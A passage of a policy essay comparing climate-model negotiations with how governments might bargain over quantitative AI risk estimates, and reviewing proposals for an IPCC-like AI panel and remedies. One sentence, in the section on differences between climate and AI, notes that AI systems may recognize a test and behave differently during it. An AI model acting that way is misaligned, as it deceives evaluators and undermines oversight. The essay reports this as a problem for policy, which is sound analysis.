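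On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

None of these announcements mentions a shared quantitative model. Governments can agree that humans should stay in control without estimating the chance that humans will lose control. To decide how much risk is acceptable, they would need an estimate or at least an agreed test. The incident channel and the compact's disclosure rules could still give modelers some of the attack data they lack, if governments share it.

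## What the climate record predicts for AI and where the comparison fails

No government has yet bargained in public over a quantitative AI risk model. The case for expecting it rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model's output determines who bears a burden.
2. No available evidence can settle the inputs that affect the output most.
3. The decision requires agreement between parties with different interests.

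The parties will probably bargain over a model's inputs if a party that expects a burden wants a different output, it can argue for different inputs without anyone proving it wrong, and the others can't simply overrule it.

There are also cases where one of the premises was false. US presidents didn't need anyone's agreement to change the social cost of carbon, so they changed its inputs by executive order. In 2013, the evidence for the carbon budget was strong enough that the governments opposed to it gave in. Jones's estimates of how much to spend on AI safety impose no burden on anyone, and no government seems to have disputed them.

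### How well the premises fit AI

Few AI risk estimates are used to assign burdens today, because the numbers with legal force mostly measure computing power or revenue. That would change if regulators had to check modeled risk against a preset limit before certifying a system, as Touzet and colleagues suggest.

Governments can also burden a company without any estimate. In June 2026 a directive from the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues point out that officials imposed and reversed the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process. Officials who can act this way need a risk model less, and companies will lobby them about the decision itself.

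The premise about evidence fits AI best. Jackson and colleagues report that when data are scarce, a model's conclusions can vary widely across the plausible range of its inputs. Estimating how much AI helps attackers may even get harder with time, because researchers need to know what attackers achieve without AI, and attacks without AI will be harder to find as more criminals use it. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it.

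Whether a decision requires agreement depends on the forum. The European Commission can fine a developer that objects, although it needs the developer's data to make its case. A treaty between the United States and China would need both governments' consent.

The history of the ozone layer suggests that governments can commit to limiting a harm before there is global technical consensus about it. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the gases that damage the layer, in 1987. According to Andresen and colleagues, the findings that strongly linked man-made gases to the observed thinning came the following year. Governments could likewise agree on rules for AI without agreeing on an estimate of its risks, in which case they would have no model inputs to bargain over. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) takes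 the opposite view, arguing that any global commitment on AI harms first requires global technical consensus.

### Five predictions

If governments do start to base decisions on AI risk estimates, the climate record supports five predictions.

| Prediction | Climate basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes gather on the link from capability to harm and on the tolerable risk | Disputes over the damage function and the discount rate | Parties argue mainly about test scores or counts of past attacks |
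| Parties resist figures that single out countries or companies | Governments cut emissions by income group from a 2014 summary | Governments with a veto approve a ranking of named developers by risk |
| Official estimates change with governments | The US carbon cost | An estimate keeps its inputs after another party takes power |
| Officials cite uncertainty to drop estimates | The US memo of May 2025 | Officials who doubt an estimate publish a wider range instead |
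| Consensus summaries omit the most divisive numbers | The 1995 summary gave no damage total with equal values for all lives | A consensus summary prints rival estimates of catastrophe side by side |

Regulators and developers would argue mostly about how capability leads to harm, because they can agree on an AI system's test score and still disagree about how much the system helps attackers. In the invented cyberattack example, a small change in the chance of success at each step brought the damage below the limit. The developer could also win by getting the limit raised. If regulators instead set limits on test scores, the argument would probably shift to which tests to use.

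The prediction that reports would avoid singling out countries and companies has already failed in one forum. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent. It also named ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as dominant suppliers. But governments had no veto over that report, and it is less damaging to a country to publish that it has a large share of computing power than that it has a large share of the risk. Readers also choose which of these figures to repeat. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives the American shares of computing power and new models but leaves out the Chinese ones.

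Official estimates of AI risk seem most likely to change with governments in the United States, where a new administration has already revoked the 2023 executive order that set a computing threshold, and where the social cost of carbon has also changed with administrations. But AI changes so quickly that a new government may have good reason to revise an estimate. An auditor could separate the effect of politics from that of changes in AI by running the new model with the previous government's inputs.

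Doubts about an estimate don't prove bad faith either, since the researchers who built the cyber models advise against relying on their exact numbers. A better test is whether officials apply the same standard to AI's benefits. The UN panel cites ten-year forecasts that range from productivity gains of less than 1 percent to output gains of 5–7 percent. A government that rejects risk estimates as too uncertain but quotes growth forecasts like these is being selective. Better evidence can weaken this tactic. Britain at first cited uncertainty to resist agreements on acid rain and North Sea pollution, but the agreements became more effective as scientific consensus grew.

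The prediction about consensus summaries should be read narrowly, because most politically sensitive passages in IPCC summaries were kept and lengthened. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes that the IPCC often focuses on numerical estimates of expected outcomes because experts can agree on those. A similar AI summary might therefore include a central estimate but leave out the worst cases, which matter most if the harm could be catastrophic.

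### Differences between climate and AI

Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and the countries that used the RAINS acid rain model could inspect one another's data. But the companies that an estimate of AI risk would burden hold much of the evidence for it. The UN panel notes that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. AI systems may also recognize a test and behave differently during it. This makes bargaining more likely and strengthens the companies' position, because they can offer access to their data in return for concessions.

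Because AI systems change quickly, parties have less reason to fight over any single estimate but more reason to fight over the rules for updating it. Each update also gives them another chance to reopen old disputes. The UN panel reports that the top score on CyberGym, a security test that measures whether AI systems can reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year. At that pace, a negotiation as long as an IPCC assessment cycle would produce an estimate for systems that hardly anyone still used.

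Agreement should be easier on AI because few countries lead its development. Of the 107 notable AI models that the UN panel counts for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 and those in China 35, and two governments can negotiate faster than the IPCC's 195. But the acid rain countries were also fairly similar, unlike the United States and China, and an agreement on the most advanced systems would mean little if either stayed out. The two might also ignore harm elsewhere. The UN panel considers developing countries especially exposed to AI misuse because they have fewer resources to defend themselves. An estimate that covered only American and Chinese losses would omit theirs, much as the domestic US carbon cost omitted damage abroad.

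Military secrecy makes a shared model less likely. A government that knows of a dangerous military system has little reason to tell its rivals, and it could reject an estimate by citing classified evidence that no one else can check. Governments are therefore more likely to agree on conduct, such as keeping humans in control of certain weapons, than on a model, although secrecy also makes those agreements hard to verify.

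Cyberattacks happen often enough to correct some estimates quickly. Suppose one model predicts 20 successful attacks in a year and another predicts 40. If investigators count 38, the lower prediction is almost certainly wrong. This works only if victims report attacks, and many avoid doing so. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a neutral body to collect reports, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. With good reporting, bargaining over cyber estimates should become less of a problem over time.

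Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are hard to correct by observation. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90 percent under the first model and 99 percent under the second. After ten such years, someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be right would still give the first a 48 percent chance. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher estimate, but it would come too late to help prevent the harm. Disputes about these risks could therefore last even longer than those about climate damage, where each decade of warming provides some new evidence.

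### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

Shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an international panel on AI safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). The panel would collect existing research instead of doing its own, make no policy proposals, and give companies a trusted body to report to. Computer scientists would lead it, not diplomats. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), whose seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

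Suleyman thought an AI panel could avoid conflicts of interest by doing no primary research and making no policy proposals. The IPCC does neither, and governments still fight over its summaries. Suleyman's proposal would avoid those fights by excluding diplomats, but some of its supporters ran companies that the panel would have to assess.

The IPCC has influenced the design of many other panels. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) mentions bodies on biodiversity and on chemicals and waste. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests an AI panel with a different voting rule from the IPCC's. Experts would write a yearly report and submit it to a council of 40 countries. Any country could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

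This would stop a single country from deleting a figure. But two-thirds of the council would also have to approve the finished report, so 14 countries could threaten to withhold approval unless the experts softened it. The UN chose a panel without such a council, which avoids this threat but gives governments less of a stake in the findings.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers could probably move faster than diplomats. Governments would have little influence over the conference, but companies might have a lot, because they fund much AI research. Even on the UN panel, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count.

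The UN's committee on atomic radiation may be a better model than the IPCC. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the committee has assessed the dangers of radiation since 1955 but leaves safety standards to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings. The paper credits this separation with preserving trust in the committee despite geopolitical tensions. The committee also gets stable funding from the UN's regular budget, while the AI panel relies on donors. However, the committee can be slow to respond to new issues and needs others to act on its findings.

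Participants in the 2026 workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would compare independently built models and present a common view. But they warned that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates of risk. An AI body would face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The climate record supports this warning more strongly for a few divisive subjects than for whole reports.

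Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* also objects that countries without their own AI research may have to rely only on the panel's account. If the panel left out a risk or framed it badly, their officials would have little way of noticing.

### Remedies and their costs

If value inputs are kept separate from factual ones, experts can estimate the harm and elected officials can decide how much to tolerate. The acid rain negotiators did roughly this when they chose how far to close the gap to the critical loads. This separation is harder when officials don't want to say publicly how many deaths or how much damage they would accept. Some inputs also mix facts and values. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model used to enforce a limit may need deliberately cautious assumptions, and how cautious to be is a value judgment. Experts could leave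 that judgment to officials by reporting their best estimate and its uncertainty without adding a safety margin.

Publishing results across a range shows whether a disagreement affects the decision. The table does this for the invented cyberattack example.

| Chance of success at each step | Yearly damage | Limit of $150 million | Limit of $250 million | Limit of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
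| 0.50 | $125 million | Within | Within | Within |
| 0.55 | $201 million | Over | Within | Within |
| 0.60 | $311 million | Over | Over | Within |
| 0.65 | $464 million | Over | Over | Within |

If officials choose the $500 million limit, the parties don't need to settle the chance of success, because every value in the table gives the same answer. They do need to settle it under either of the lower limits, where the range only shows them what to argue about. People can also quote whichever end of a range suits them.

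Using several models reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, but someone has to decide how to combine the results. Weather forecasters constantly check their models' accuracy and can weight them by it. Nobody can do that for models of AI catastrophe, so the weights would become another input to bargain over. Equal weights avoid that argument but give parties a reason to add models. If three models estimate damage at $100 million, $200 million and $300 million, the average is $200 million. A company that funds two more models, each with an estimate of $100 million, lowers the average to $160 million. A rule about which models qualify would help, though the parties would bargain over the rule.

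Two models can rank safeguards in the same order even when their estimates of the risk differ greatly. Suppose safeguards A, B and C would prevent $60 million, $30 million and $10 million of damage a year under one model, and five times as much under another. If the safeguards cost the same, a company that can afford only one should choose A under either model. But if A costs $100 million a year, it is worth buying only under the second model. Rankings therefore help a company spend a fixed safety budget, but they can't determine how large the budget should be or whether a system is safe enough to release.

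Fixing a limit before anyone knows the results makes it harder for a party to choose one that its own system meets. But parties can often guess the results. When European negotiators settled on a computing threshold, they could already tell which leading models it would cover. A fixed limit also concentrates pressure on the factual inputs, since nothing else can be changed, and it can become outdated, as computing thresholds already have. The workshop participants generally favored updating risk models after events such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates. If governments agreed on a list of such events in advance, they would have less room to time an update for political reasons.

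The rules for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel protect their technical reports from editing, which removes the most direct way to bargain over the text. But governments can more easily ignore a report they never approved, and the United States declined to back Bengio's. Governments may also shift their pressure to appointments and funding. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling donations so that no government's money pays for a particular report, separating the panel's scientific work from its UN secretariat, and publishing records of its deliberations. Governments that want their own text could negotiate a separate statement about which findings they accept. Readers could then compare it with the experts' version and easily spot any deletions.

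Most of these remedies work better if outsiders can check the model, but some details of an AI risk model could help attackers. Workshop participants suggested publishing a model's general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. That is sensible for a step-by-step account of a biological attack, but the sensitive details may also include the probabilities that the parties dispute. Outsiders could see how much each US administration's choices changed the carbon cost because the inputs were public. If an AI risk model's inputs were secret, outsiders would have to trust the reviewers, and governments and companies would probably bargain over who the reviewers are.
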